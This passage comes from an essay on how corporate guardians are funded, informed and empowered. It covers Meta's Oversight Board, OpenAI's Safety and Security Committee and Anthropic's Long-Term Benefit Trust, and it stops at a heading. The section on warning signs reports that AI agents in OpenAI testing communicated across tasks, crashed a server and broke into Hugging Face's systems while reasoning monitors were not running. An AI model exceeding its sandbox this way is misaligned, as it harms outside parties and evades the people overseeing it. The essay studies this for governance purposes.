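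AFP's *Zuckerberg: new Facebook panel can overrule him* (2019) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, promised that the Oversight Board's rulings would bind the company even if he disagreed with them. This power is real but narrow. In 2024 users and Meta sent the Board 558,235 appeals, and it issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. On general policy it can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that Meta has carried out, made progress on or was already doing 74% of the 317 recommendations the Board has made since 2021. That figure relies partly on Meta's word. Published information confirmed that Meta had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out 47, about a third of the total. Meta had declined 46 and left out or reworded 26.

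In 2021 the Board found that Facebook had not told it enough about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and shielded some of them from the normal rules. Earlier, when Facebook asked the Board to review the suspension of Donald Trump's account, it did not mention cross-check until the Board asked whether the account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook later told the Board that cross-check affected only a "small number of decisions".

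In late September 2021, after the newspaper's report, Facebook asked the Board for advice on cross-check. The Board agreed, but in October it said publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The company accepted that its wording could mislead. It had claimed that cross-check was designed to protect human rights, but in advice published in December 2022, the Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns.

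The Board's members were willing to accuse the company that funded them of withholding information, which is good evidence against capture, at least at the time. But they learned the scale of the programme from a newspaper, and could not have objected to it before then, even with a secure income.

Facebook put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and pledged another $150 million in 2022, which the trust can spend only on the Board, according to Engadget's *Meta commits another $150 million to its Oversight Board*. The trust is irrevocable, so the company cannot take back money it has paid in. Accounts of the next commitment, in 2024, differ. The Board's annual report describes a $30 million contribution that would fund it through 2027, while Reuters reports at least $30 million a year for three years.

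The Board was already cutting its budget by then. It also added its co-chairs to the managers of the company that runs its operations and sets its budget. This gives the members more control over their resources, but it also means that the people who lead the Board's judgments on Meta must now think about how to pay for its work. In December 2025, Dawn's *Facebook board admits 'frustrations' in oversight work* (2025) reported that a review of the Board's first five years had acknowledged "frustrations" with its arm's-length role.

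The following March, Meta called the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" in Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Two weeks later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Platformer's sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly in 2026 and signalled more cuts for the next two years. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board, which can weaken an overseer even if its budget stays the same.

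In May 2026 Meta agreed to fund the Board's work through 2028. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, welcomed the decision in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* but gave no amount. Reuters put the amount at $13 million. If the earlier commitment was $30 million a year, the new funding is less than half of what the Board previously received for one year, although the trust may have had savings left.

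There is little sign that these cuts softened the Board's public criticism of Meta. In September 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement on Meta's plan to test community notes, in which users add context to each other's posts, in 16 Latin American countries. In October its co-chairs issued another, on Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of an Instagram account linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical faults for the removals. Public statements are only part of the Board's work, and outsiders cannot see whether its members have become more cautious in choosing cases. Still, the available evidence points to erosion rather than capture.

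There is also no proof that Meta cut the money to punish the Board. Platformer reported that the company wanted savings to help fund its AI infrastructure. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) links the threat to Meta's wider retreat from moderation, after a year of dismantling much of its system and giving the work to AI and users. A guardian can lose its income only because the company no longer cares about the problem the guardian was meant to solve.

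### What a locked endowment protects

Money already in an irrevocable trust protects a guardian from retaliation until it runs out, but it doesn't secure the next payment. This probably explains how Meta could cut funding in 2026 when the Board had expected to have enough through 2027, since promised contributions aren't part of the trust until they are paid.

Suppose a guardian costs $30 million a year and its investments earn 4% above inflation. An endowment of $130 million would last just under five years. To last forever, the endowment would have to earn $30 million a year above inflation, which would take $750 million ($30 million ÷ 0.04).

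When a guardian's funding can run out, the company's influence grows as the balance falls. A guardian with five years of money can ignore an angry chief executive, but one with a year left has to consider how its next ruling will affect negotiations for more money. Companies tend to be most generous at the start, when they need a guardian's credibility. By the time the money runs low, public attention may have moved on and the managers may have other priorities.

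A company that will not pay for a permanent endowment could pay several years ahead. If each year's payment covered the guardian's costs five years later, the company could still withdraw, but the guardian would have five years to find other funding or tell the public what had happened. An annual payment protects the guardian much less, because managers can stop it almost at once. The owner of Ben & Jerry's, for example, cut the funding of the brand's charitable foundation.

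Finding other funders is difficult. Platformer reported that one option for the Oversight Board's trust was to break with Meta and set up a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms. More clients would make the Board less dependent on any one of them, but companies that can choose whether to hire it might prefer a more lenient overseer, as Gujarat's factories did.

### An endowment in the company's own shares

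The OpenAI Foundation depends on the company it oversees in a different way, because its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. Investors valued OpenAI much more highly in early 2026, so the stake is probably worth more now.

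This looks like a severe conflict of interest. If the Foundation's safety committee delayed a product and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on the October 2025 figures. The loss would reduce the Foundation's charitable spending, not the committee members' wealth, but that could make the bias harder to notice. Members could sincerely believe that the extra money would cure diseases, and "moral seduction" works best when the convenient conclusion also seems noble. Like the eighty auditors with their struggling client, members may also hesitate to issue a warning that could damage the company.

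The stake may instead make the Foundation strong. Managers cannot stop paying it, because it owns the shares outright. It can afford its own lawyers and scientists, and other investors have to take a shareholder of that size seriously. Several Danish foundations have drawn their wealth from shares in the companies they control for generations. But OpenAI's shares are not listed on a stock exchange, so a foundation that needs cash must find a buyer or wait for dividends, and managers may have some influence over both.

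Whether the Foundation's large stake in OpenAI is a reason for caution or leniency depends on who would suffer the harm. If a disaster would also ruin OpenAI, the Foundation's financial interest matches the public's, and the stake is a reason for caution. If OpenAI could profit while other people were harmed, the stake is a reason to let it. A guardian exists mainly for the second kind of case, since ordinary shareholders already have a reason to prevent the first.

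The Foundation could reduce its dependence on OpenAI without giving up much. Its power to appoint OpenAI's directors does not come from the size of its shareholding, so in principle it could sell shares and keep that power. On the October 2025 figures, selling less than 0.6% of its stake would raise $750 million, enough to fund a $30 million-a-year oversight staff permanently from other investments. The staff's salaries would then not depend on OpenAI's share price, although the members who act on the staff's advice would still be responsible for the rest of the stake.

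## How can a guardian know what managers do not tell it?

A guardian body with strict members and secure funding can still fail because it doesn't know what is happening inside the company, as Meta's Oversight Board discovered with cross-check. Most members are outsiders with other jobs, and they depend on managers for nearly everything they learn about the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with its members, as Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Managers may respond to the appointment of tougher members by telling them less, which would weaken that remedy.

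### Why managers may tell a stricter board less

The standard model of this problem comes from Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, which the Journal of Finance published in a later version in 2007. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him or her, and it does both better when it is well informed. The chief executive wants the advice but dislikes the interference. The model has five steps:

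1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to overrule the chief executive.
2. The chief executive learns which projects are open to the company. The board sometimes finds out by itself, but otherwise it knows only what the chief executive passes on.
3. The chief executive decides whether to tell the board.
4. The board investigates. If it knows which projects are available, it can work out which one is best for shareholders. It also decides how hard to try to take over the decision.
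5. If the board succeeds, it picks the project. If it fails, it gives advice and the chief executive picks, with a bias towards a somewhat different project from the one shareholders would want.

The chief executive also gets a private benefit, *b*, from keeping control. This might be enjoyment of power, or the respect of subordinates who would think less of a boss the board had overruled.

In the model, the loss from a bad choice is the square of its distance from the best project. Without useful advice, the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project has a variance of 1/12. Good advice reduces the variance to *v*. Some uncertainty remains because the board keeps its advice vague to limit the effect of the chief executive's bias. The benefit of telling the board is therefore 1/12 − *v*.

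The cost is that an informed board intervenes more often. With independence *I*, sharing the information raises the chance of intervention by *I* × *v*. Each extra intervention costs the chief executive *b*, less a small gain of *v* because an informed board at least chooses accurately. The chief executive therefore tells the board only if

1/12 − *v* ≥ *I* × *v* × (*b* − *v*).

Suppose the chief executive's preferred project is 1/12 away from the shareholders'. The model's formulas then give *v* = 1/36, and an informed board is five times as likely to intervene as an uninformed one. The chief executive will talk to the board only if its independence is no greater than 2/(*b* − 1/36), where *b* is the value of control. If control is worth 2, the chief executive will talk even to a fully independent board. If it is worth 4, the chief executive stops talking once independence passes about one-half,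 and if it is worth 8, about one-quarter. These units are arbitrary. Each doubling of the value of control roughly halves the independence that the chief executive will accept. Just past that limit, the board learns nothing from the chief executive, so shareholders may do best with a board that is slightly too friendly but well informed.

This result fails in several situations. A chief executive who cares little about control will be open with any board. If the board can usually find things out by itself, shareholders may prefer full independence and accept the chief executive's silence. The conflict also disappears if one board advises and another monitors, as in Germany. The chief executive can confide in the advisers, provided they don't pass the information on, and the monitoring board may as well be fully independent. But that board may know very little. Adams and Ferreira quote an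 account of German companies that says the flow of information from managers to supervisors is often "sparse".

They also assume that the board cannot punish a chief executive for withholding information. In principle it could, but part-time directors may not know what there was to report. Rules that spell out what managers must report can therefore change the result.

Most guardian bodies cannot make the bargain that the model describes, in which a chief executive shares information and gets useful advice in return. A body that exists to protect absent parties may have little advice that a chief executive wants. If its advice is worth nothing, a chief executive who values control gains nothing by sharing information and will stay silent however friendly the members are. Adams and Ferreira set that case aside because the board then has only one real job. But the case is probably common among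 guardians, and there, appointing friendlier members would weaken oversight without yielding much information.

### Outside directors at opaque companies

Researchers can't observe what a chief executive leaves out of a briefing, but they can check whether outside directors do less good where information is harder to get. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) did this in *When are outside directors effective?*, using the American reforms that Coles and colleagues later used to study co-option and rules from the same period that required all audit committee members to be independent directors. They compared the change in performance between 2000 and 2005 at companies that had to add outside directors with the change at companies that already complied.

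They judged how hard each company was to understand from the forecasts of stock market analysts. A company counted as opaque if few analysts followed it, if their earnings forecasts varied widely, or if the average forecast turned out to be badly wrong. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, gives the results for a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors:

| Measure of performance | Most transparent quarter of companies | Most opaque quarter |
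|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Across all companies together, adding independent directors had no significant effect, which may be why earlier studies had found so little.

Outsiders may do badly at an opaque company because its business is hard to understand, so these results don't show that managers kept quiet. Tung adds that analysts are a rough stand-in for directors, who see much more, and that companies can influence analysts' forecasts through the guidance they give. The study measures benefits to shareholders, so it can only suggest what would happen to a guardian with a different purpose. Directors' expertise had no significant effect on performance, which is some reason to doubt that a guardian can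 make up for poor information by appointing experts.

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) examine the trade-off between monitoring and advice more directly. They studied boards where most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored better: chief executives got less excess pay, their departures followed performance more closely, and the companies manipulated earnings less. But the companies also made worse acquisitions and had lower market values, especially if their operations were complex. Executives may have told these directors less, or the directors may have been too busy monitoring to give good advice.

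Committees also tend to work without managers present. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015) found that committees' share of all board activity rose from 36% to 47% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main American governance reform of 2002. They saw no sign that the increase made companies more valuable.

Friendlier boards don't seem to be the answer, even for shareholders. Tung describes research by Hwang and Kim on the chief executives and boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. Chief executives earned $3.3 million less, out of an average of $12.8 million, where most directors had no financial or family connection to them and shared fewer than two social ties with them, such as the same university, military service or home region. The higher pay at the other companies went with worse results, though we would expect better ones if friendly directors were worth having because managers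 confided in them.

Armstrong's *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examined the same period of reform and found that companies can adjust their transparency to suit the needs of their board. A guardian that insists on information may therefore get more of it, particularly if it can make managers wait.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under commitments that OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices. It can demand changes and even halt the release of a model that already meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group ordinarily assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or somebody acting for him decides whether the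 model is safe enough to release. To disagree with that decision, the committee has to learn enough about the model in time to intervene.

The committee has used its authority to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other requests for information or data before a final review had also ended up delaying a model, and that the committee had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and from Encode AI, reported the testimony and found it encouraging, but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used these powers.

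The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who stays silent loses only advice. If a committee can hold up a product until managers answer its questions, silence loses the company time and money, so managers have a reason to reply quickly and fully.

The overlap between OpenAI's two boards complicates this. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics one year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for those nine "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap does let directors use what they hear from managers at the company in their work at the Foundation. But managers know this, and if they would be wary of a strict monitor, they have the same reason to be wary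 of a company board made up largely of the same people.

### The warning signs before July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain lists earlier moments when staff had noticed that something was wrong:

- In May, a team saw that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand the significance.
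- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Even after the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack.

There is no public information on when the committee learned of any of these events, or whether it did so before the disclosure. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation.

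This makes the case difficult to judge. If nobody told the committee, its right to halt releases was useless during those weeks. If somebody did tell it and it agreed to let the tests resume, the problem was its judgment, not a lack of information. Kolter testified too early to cover the decisions of June and July, so the testimony cannot settle the question.

Managers did not necessarily hide what they knew. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive always has the important information and decides whether to share it. At OpenAI, different employees seem to have held separate pieces of it, and some did not recognise what they had seen. The company has acknowledged that the automated monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. Even an honest chief executive might have had little to report in May. A guardian that gets all its information from managers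 will miss what they do not know, as well as anything they choose to leave out.

### Part-time members and missing reports

Not For Private Gain's most practical criticism is that the committee consists only of part-time board members and has no known staff. The Foundation has hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but there is no public evidence that anyone oversees the company full time. As of September 2026, the Foundation also had no chief executive. OpenAI must provide it with staff and resources free of charge, but the agreement setting out the details is secret. Borrowed employees would be an imperfect solution anyway, because their careers would depend on the managers they were helping to oversee.

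Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so the committee could still have oversight staff who do no research. But Taylor's answer suggests that he expects safety expertise to stay inside the company, which would leave the committee dependent on the people it reviews.

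The clearest change since then is a new member, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the committee. He can also attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Taylor said that Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen the committee's oversight. His appointment does not solve the shortage of time, because he is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations there.

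Christiano also does not look like a friendly choice for OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and argued that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

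By that standard, outsiders have little information. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not published the first by September 2026, and the restructuring's first anniversary came in late October. Not For Private Gain says the report should explain how the committee learned of the incidents and what it did about them, and give numbers for the committee's staff and funding. General assurances that the committee is well supported would be much less useful, because nobody could compare them from year to year.

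### Ways to learn without relying on managers

A guardian with its own staff and budget would have people with time to read technical reports and notice when answers are inconsistent. But those staff would also need access to the company's systems and people. Independent checkers have a good record where they can see what they are checking, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated auditors' pollution readings.

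Direct access to employees would have been valuable at OpenAI, where ordinary staff saw the warning signs first. A guardian should talk regularly with engineers it chooses itself rather than wait for staff to raise an alarm, because people won't raise one if they don't understand what they have seen. These conversations would be more likely to bring out an odd detail that nobody had thought worth reporting.

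Employees must also believe that they can speak safely. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the way the company had handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking a story to the press and said their contacts with outside experts had been part of their jobs. This is only their side, and it can't establish whether OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them. But employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably talk less, even if every dismissal was fair. The letter reached the committee directly, but by then its writers could no longer see what was happening inside the company.

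A whistleblower channel lets employees report to the guardian in confidence without going through their managers. Unlike regular interviews, it depends on an employee realising that something is wrong and deciding to risk reporting it. Meta's Oversight Board learned the scale of cross-check only when the press reported on internal documents. No public record shows OpenAI's committee learning anything important through a confidential channel, although a channel that worked well might leave no such record.

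Outside evaluators have already done useful work at OpenAI. In August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. The three former employees worried that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to limit such partnerships.

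OpenAI went further in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside groups to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from within the company. The programme has protocols for talking with employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. These groups have technical skills and time that part-time directors lack. But they work under the company's own programme, and Gujarat's auditors became much more honest only after factories lost the power to choose them. The committee would get more from evaluators if it selected them and received their findings before managers could edit them.

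Finally, a duty to notify requires managers to report certain events without being asked. Anthropic's trustees, for example, have a right to advance notice of some decisions. Such a duty addresses the weakness that Adams and Ferreira identified, because a guardian can punish managers for failing to report what the rules required. But a vaguely worded duty, such as one to report "serious" incidents, might have achieved nothing on 27 June, when staff thought the tests could continue. A duty to report any agent that gets access to a system outside its test would leave less room for judgment, though it would still depend on somebody detecting the access.

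| Source of information | Main weakness | Record of use |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff and budget | Staff may lack access to the company's systems | Independent checks worked in Gujarat; OpenAI's committee has no known staff |
| Direct access to employees | Employees may fear for their jobs | Dismissed employees wrote to OpenAI's committee |
| Whistleblower channel | Somebody must recognise the problem and take a risk | Leaked documents exposed cross-check, but through the press |
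| Outside evaluators | The company may choose them and limit what they see | METR and Redwood Research investigated the 2026 incident |
| Duty to notify | Managers must detect the event and accept that the rule covers it | No public record of such a notice to OpenAI's committee before the July disclosure |
| Refusing approval until managers answer | It works only when managers need approval | OpenAI's committee has delayed several models this way |

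Refusing approval has the clearest record at OpenAI, but every use that Kolter described came before a final review of a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so managers may not have needed the committee's consent. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which safety and security decisions require the committee's approval. If managers needed the committee's consent to resume a test after agents had escaped their limits, they would have had to explain the 4 July crash to it before restarting on 7 July.

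## Can investors or founders override Anthropic's trust?

A guardian that learns of a problem in time still needs the power to act on it, which a company's owners can sometimes take away. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of the company's directors. Since 2023, Anthropic has changed both that right and the rules on who can end it, most recently when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

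### Four ways to weaken a guardian without its consent

The owners of a Delaware company have four main legal routes:

- They can amend the charter to remove or narrow the guardian's rights.
- They can end the trust itself. A trust runs on its own written agreement, which may let outsiders change or dissolve it without touching the company's charter.
- They can create a new class of shares with more votes, or add seats to the board, so that the guardian keeps its rights but those rights count for less.
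- They can merge the company into another one, or convert it into a different kind of entity, under a new charter that leaves the guardian out.

A guardian that holds a whole class of shares can block an amendment that would harm that class, but it has less protection against other routes, such as a new share class or a merger. Creating a new class for someone else does not change the guardian's own shares, so the guardian ordinarily gets no vote on it. Delaware courts also treat a merger as a separate procedure from an amendment, even when the effect is the same. In 1998, the state's Supreme Court let Avatex's preferred shareholders vote on a merger that would have wiped out their rights, because their charter covered changes made by merger as well as by amendment. In 1989, shareholders whose charter lacked that wording had lost a similar case.

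A guardian that elects most of the directors has a further defence, because the board must approve a charter amendment or a merger before shareholders vote on it. Directors who take the guardian's purpose seriously can therefore stop either one. The public benefit form makes it easier for them to refuse a high offer, since it lets them weigh interests other than those of shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. The offer was so high that the directors' duties to shareholders would have obliged them to accept it even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner.

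None of this helps if the trust's own agreement lets shareholders dissolve it directly, since the board may then have no part in the decision. Outsiders have found this route the hardest to assess at Anthropic.

### The trust from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and created a special class of stock for it, Class T, which has no economic value but lets it elect directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), writing as Anthropic's outside counsel, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain the power to elect a board majority over time. It could elect one of five directors in early 2024, two from that July and three from that November.

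During those months, critics argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic's executives had picked the first trustees, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. Amazon and Google were big investors, so a few companies might have been able to reach the threshold together. Some critics also imagined an activist investor buying enough shares to end the trust, installing managers who cared only about profit, and selling once the share price had risen.

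The charter of the time partly addresses these worries. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes a clause that allowed the trust's rights to be amended in either of two ways. The first required 75% of the voting power, rising to 85% in November 2025, a year after the trust's right to elect directors had fully phased in. The second required separate votes of particular shareholders and, in its later form, included a requirement for 75% of the founders' voting common stock. A rising threshold makes sense for a new institution, which is most likely to need correction early on. But people who quote only the 85% figure leave out the second route, which involved the founders.

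According to Longterm Wiki, the 75% and 85% thresholds also excluded non-voting preferred shares and the trust's own Class T shares. Investors without votes therefore have no say in whether the trust survives. If 30% of a company's stock has no vote, 85% of the votes is only 59.5% of the stock, and holders of just over 10.5% of the stock can block a change.

The trust was slow to use its power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. It had that power from November 2024, but its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, says the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026.

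The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, one of the trust's appointees, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors appointed by the trust: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and former White House official Chris Liddell. Shareholders had elected the other three, Yasmin Razavi and two of Anthropic's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

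Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the three directors elected by shareholders could outvote the trust's three on most matters. The trust lacked a majority only because it had not filled a vacancy.

The trustees have changed quickly. Of the five who took office in 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. In January Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but by late October he was no longer a trustee. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy. Shah is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair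 of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since none of the four trustees built a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have. The trustees are experienced and prominent, and may be harder to pressure than specialists who depend on the AI industry for work. But they will need others to tell them when a technical explanation from managers doesn't make sense.

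### Who controls the listed company

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
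|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | One share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | No | One share that elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

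The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one of those three. Now the founders can elect all three by themselves. The trust still elects four of the seven directors, so it has formally lost no power.

However, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. If whoever holds that approval right refuses, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, which is not a majority. The trust had also signed a voting agreement before the listing. In October, when that agreement was not public, loops pointed out that it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

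Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote and must tell the board's nominating and governance committee about an appointment in advance. Daniela Amodei, one of the company's top managers, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts any "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The trust's control of the board is therefore the legal reason that Amodei can sit on the committee that gets advance notice of new trustees.

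Advance notice lets managers object in private before an appointment is final, though it doesn't give them a veto. Trustees may learn something useful from the committee's reaction. But if they drop even a few strict candidates to keep relations friendly, the effect on a five-member body could be large.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It acts by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the charter in force before the listing, it also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the company's shares. The directors it had chosen could then try to stop them.

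Issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' share, and founders keep their say over it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. This matters because each has promised to give away 80%, and none of them owns much of the company to begin with. Dario Amodei had about 2% in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

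Two people could therefore eventually control 50.1% of the general vote. If the last three founders were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other, the siblings would be a majority.

Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors, each serving a three-year term, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trust's share has no expiry date.

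### What became of the 85% threshold

The 85% threshold comes from a version of the charter that Anthropic replaced in September 2026. In the new version, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. Class T could be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

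The October registration statement made a further change. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, a class of stock that gives employees no money and almost no votes. Popular AI says Class E gives them a vote on "specified protections", and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described the plan as giving employees a tie-breaking vote on some issues.

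The 85% figure is therefore unreliable for the listed company. Investors who buy Class A shares cannot win any general vote against the founders, whatever the threshold, because they hold only 49.9% of the votes. The founders seem unable to overrule the trust alone, but they may need only their employees' support.

Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock ceasing to exist or passing to someone not committed to the mission. KSL quotes the filing's explanation that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. But without the trust, only shareholders could hold them to it, and the founders would have the most votes.

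It is hard to predict how much protection the employees provide. They know far more about the company than outside investors do, and many joined because of its mission. But the founders are also their bosses, and most employees presumably own shares that would lose value if the trust blocked a profitable product. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive against a guardian body in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. Employees would be a much better check if they could vote in secret, after hearing the trustees' side, than if they had to sign a public letter.

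### How an 85% rule works

The old threshold still illustrates how whose votes count can matter more than the percentage required. Suppose ending a trust takes 85% of all the votes in a company.

If every share has one vote, holders of just over 15% can save the trust by withholding their support. They don't need to organise a campaign or agree about anything else.

Anthropic has given its founders one share with 50.1% of the vote. If that share counts towards the 85% needed to end the trust, nobody can end it without the founders' support, because everyone else holds only 49.9%. With the founders in favour, reaching 85% would take another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the remaining votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

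| Position of the founders | Class A votes needed to end the trust | Who can save the trust |
|---|---|---|
| No founders' share exists | 85% | Holders of just over 15% of Class A |
| Founders want to end it | About 70% | Holders of just over 30% of Class A |
| Founders want to keep it | Impossible | The founders alone |
| Founders can't agree, so their share follows the public's votes | 85% | Holders of just over 15% of Class A |

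The founders' share therefore makes the trust much safer when the founders support it and less safe when they don't. Under the earlier 75% threshold, the founders would need only about half of the Class A votes.

The founders also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg estimates that each has about 240 million, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company for all seven. At least a third of the company's stock has no vote, so these shares might give them another seven percentage points in a general vote. They would then need about 65% of everyone else's votes instead of 70%. This influence will shrink as they give their shares away.

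Many small investors never vote, which helps the trust if the rule counts every share and not only those voted. If only 65% of Class A votes were cast, all for ending the trust, the total with the founders would be 82.5%, and the trust would survive. The same threshold protects the trust much less at a private company, where a dozen large investors might quickly agree to end it.

A takeover would avoid the turnout problem, because the buyer could vote all the shares itself, but it would be extremely expensive. Class A is at most about two-thirds of a company that expected to be worth $1.5 trillion, so 85% of it would cost about $850 billion before any premium. The activist investor critics describe was a more realistic threat when Anthropic was small.

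### Protection that depends on the founders

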